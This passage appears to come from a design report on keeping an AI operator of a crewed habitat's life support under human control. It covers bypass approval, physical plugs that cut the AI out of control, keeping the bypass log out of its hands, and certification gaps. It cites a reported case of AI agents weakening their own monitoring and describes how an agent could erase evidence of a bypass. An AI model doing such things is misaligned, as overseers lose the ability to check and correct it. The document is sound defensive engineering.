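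The four people in the habitat are workers, managers and residents at once, and nobody will inspect them. If false bad-air alarms wake them three nights in a row, one of them will eventually unplug the alarm. Telling them not to would help less than fixing the trip point or giving them a safe way to do awkward jobs. For example, a clear window over the removal unit's fan would let someone look for the source of a rattle without taking off the cover.

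### When the AI operator also runs the maintenance

An AI operator with no access to the interlocks can still weaken them through the people who maintain them. Scheduling repairs, writing procedures, ordering parts and keeping records all affect whether the protection works, and people would naturally give these jobs to the AI because they are tedious and language models do them well.

If the agent controls the schedule, it can postpone a proof test or arrange work on both removal units in the same week. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a predictive maintenance system that can only read plant data. In their example, the risk of a bad prediction is that someone replaces a part too early. In the habitat, a bad prediction could be far more serious if it let the crew skip a test. The proof-test dates should therefore be on a printed calendar that only the crew can change.

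A written procedure can fail because of one missing line. At Buncefield, the people doing the work never received the information about the padlock. An agent that shortened a 40-page manual to one page could drop a detail like that without bad intent. The crew should work from the manufacturer's procedure, on paper, for the dozen or so devices that keep them alive. The agent can explain a step but should not rewrite it.

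Parts are harder to control because a wrong part may look like the correct one. The habitat's relief valve uses a 30-newton spring. With a 25-newton spring, the valve would open at 50 kPa, below the normal cabin pressure, and air would leak out continuously. With a 40-newton spring, it would stay shut until 80 kPa. HSE advises labelling spares so that people cannot confuse similar parts. The crew should also measure the force of every new spring before fitting it, whoever ordered it.

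The AI operator should not maintain the bypass log, which records which protective devices are disabled. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. An agent that can edit the log could also remove the evidence of a bypass, or list a bypass as closed based only on a message.

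Letting the agent read the records would still be useful. At Buncefield, no one connected 14 separate faults, and an agent checking the logs daily would probably have spotted the pattern if people had entered the faults. It could also have noticed that the tank's level reading had stopped rising while petrol was still flowing in. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm for that mismatch. If the log is on paper, the crew can photograph each page for the agent without giving it any control over the original.

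The agent's commands should also be logged under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend for AI systems. If the agent used a crew member's login, the log would show that the crew member had approved a command that no one had seen.

### Who may approve a bypass, and for how long

The crew will sometimes need to bypass an interlock, for example to clean a sensor. BFPA's *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), a rule sheet from a British trade association, tells workers to obtain authorisation before they disable safety equipment or deviate from a procedure. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* adds that a temporary change may not exceed its approved scope or duration without a new review. HSE also wants sites to record, monitor and review every override.

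In the habitat, two crew members should have to agree to any bypass. One first checks the air on a meter that the AI cannot influence, and the other then does the work. The AI may suggest a repair, but its approval should never count as one of the two. Agreement from mission control would be a further check, as long as it comes over the voice link that does not pass through the AI.

A physical plug can enforce several of these rules. If each of the two carbon dioxide interlocks has a bypass socket and the habitat carries only one plug that fits them, the crew cannot bypass both at once. Inserting the plug also opens a contact in the fallback relay's circuit, so the AI operator loses control of the plant, and the fallback controller runs it until someone removes the plug and resets the relay. A long red ribbon on the plug makes the bypass visible across the compartment, and the plug's holder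 hangs beside the table where the crew eat, so they can see when it is empty.

A clockwork timer in the socket should end each bypass after two hours. In the worst case, all carbon dioxide removal stops as the bypass begins, while two of the crew are exercising. The carbon dioxide level would then rise from 0.4 kPa to about 1.2 kPa by the time the trip is restored, still well below the harmful level of 2 kPa. If the timer runs out while someone is repairing the second removal unit, the locked isolating switch still protects them.

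A broken sensor with no spare could need a bypass for longer than two hours. The crew should treat this as a change to the habitat rather than keep rewinding the timer. They might hang a battery-powered alarm beside the broken sensor, agree on a repair date, and have one person check the level by hand every few hours. This protection is weaker, and a tired crew may skip checks, but it is safer than a bypass that everyone has stopped noticing, like the programming key left in the wrong position before the Triton attack.

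People can also make their own plugs. DGUV's respondents reported that some machines came from the manufacturer with substitute actuators, spare parts that make a guard's switch behave as if the guard were closed. A habitat with a 3D printer could produce a second bypass plug in an hour, and an AI operator could supply the drawing. An unusual connector would make copying harder. The monthly inspection should include checking both sockets for plugs, because counting the official plugs would miss a homemade one.

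As with the changeover switch, one person should be enough to restore protection, so anyone may pull out the plug at any time.

The crew do not need to repeat the whole commissioning sequence after a software update, since a new model does not change the relays. But if the update changes which equipment the AI can reach, they should disconnect the AI and resend every forbidden command. This test takes one or two days, which is a good reason to install updates rarely.

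### What an assessor can certify

An outside assessor could already certify the habitat's relay circuits, safety computers and the valves they operate against IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. The AI operator is harder to certify because the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, contains little guidance on AI beyond advising against using it to correct faults above the lowest of the standard's four safety levels.

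Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, describes the international standards work as of May 2026. Belliardi is secretary of the committee responsible for industrial automation standards, though the opinions in the presentation are his own. A technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, is available, but technical reports contain no requirements that an assessor could certify against. Requirements are due in ISO/IEC 22440. All three of its parts were still in progress, as were a new edition of IEC 61508 and a series on industrial agents, IEC 63718.

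Belliardi also explains why AI agents fit the existing methods badly. Agents can change roles, their probabilistic behaviour makes risk hard to quantify, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. A fault may require retraining the whole model instead of repairing one component. He thinks that safety depends on security standards for AI in manufacturing, and that these are further behind than the functional safety standards. The security agencies say that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

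The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. This requirement covers AI that performs a safety function, so a supplier could argue that the habitat's AI operator only runs the plant while relays provide the safety. A supplier could also argue that a model no longer evolves once its training has finished. The regulation also exempts seagoing ships and the machinery on board, and it was written for machines sold in Europe, not spacecraft.

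NASA's human-rating certification comes closest to covering the whole habitat. It is a written authorisation from the agency's Administrator to operate a crewed system within set limits on defined missions, and a spacecraft needs it before its first crewed flight. Under NASA's definition, the AI operator would count as critical software. But the requirements predate language-model agents, because the 2023 technical standard carried them over unchanged and NASA left many of its experts' comments for a later revision. They apply only to systems that NASA develops, operates, or uses for its missions, so a private habitat with no NASA crew would not need the certification.

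| Scheme | Status | Main gap for the example habitat |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | In force, with a new edition of IEC 61508 in progress | No method for certifying a language-model agent |
| ISO/IEC 22440 | In progress in May 2026 | No published requirements to certify against |
| IEC 63718 | In progress in May 2026 | Safety and security of agents still to be worked out |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | May not cover an AI operator that performs no formal safety function |
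| NASA human-rating | In force for NASA missions | Requirements older than AI agents, and no duty on private habitats |

An assessor could examine the claim that the crew would survive any command the AI operator can send, even with two faults already present. This is narrower than certifying that the AI operator will run life support safely, for which none of these schemes currently provides a sound basis. The wiring drawings, commissioning results and proof-test records would all be evidence for the narrower claim. The certificate should list every piece of equipment the AI operator can reach and lapse as soon as that list changes.
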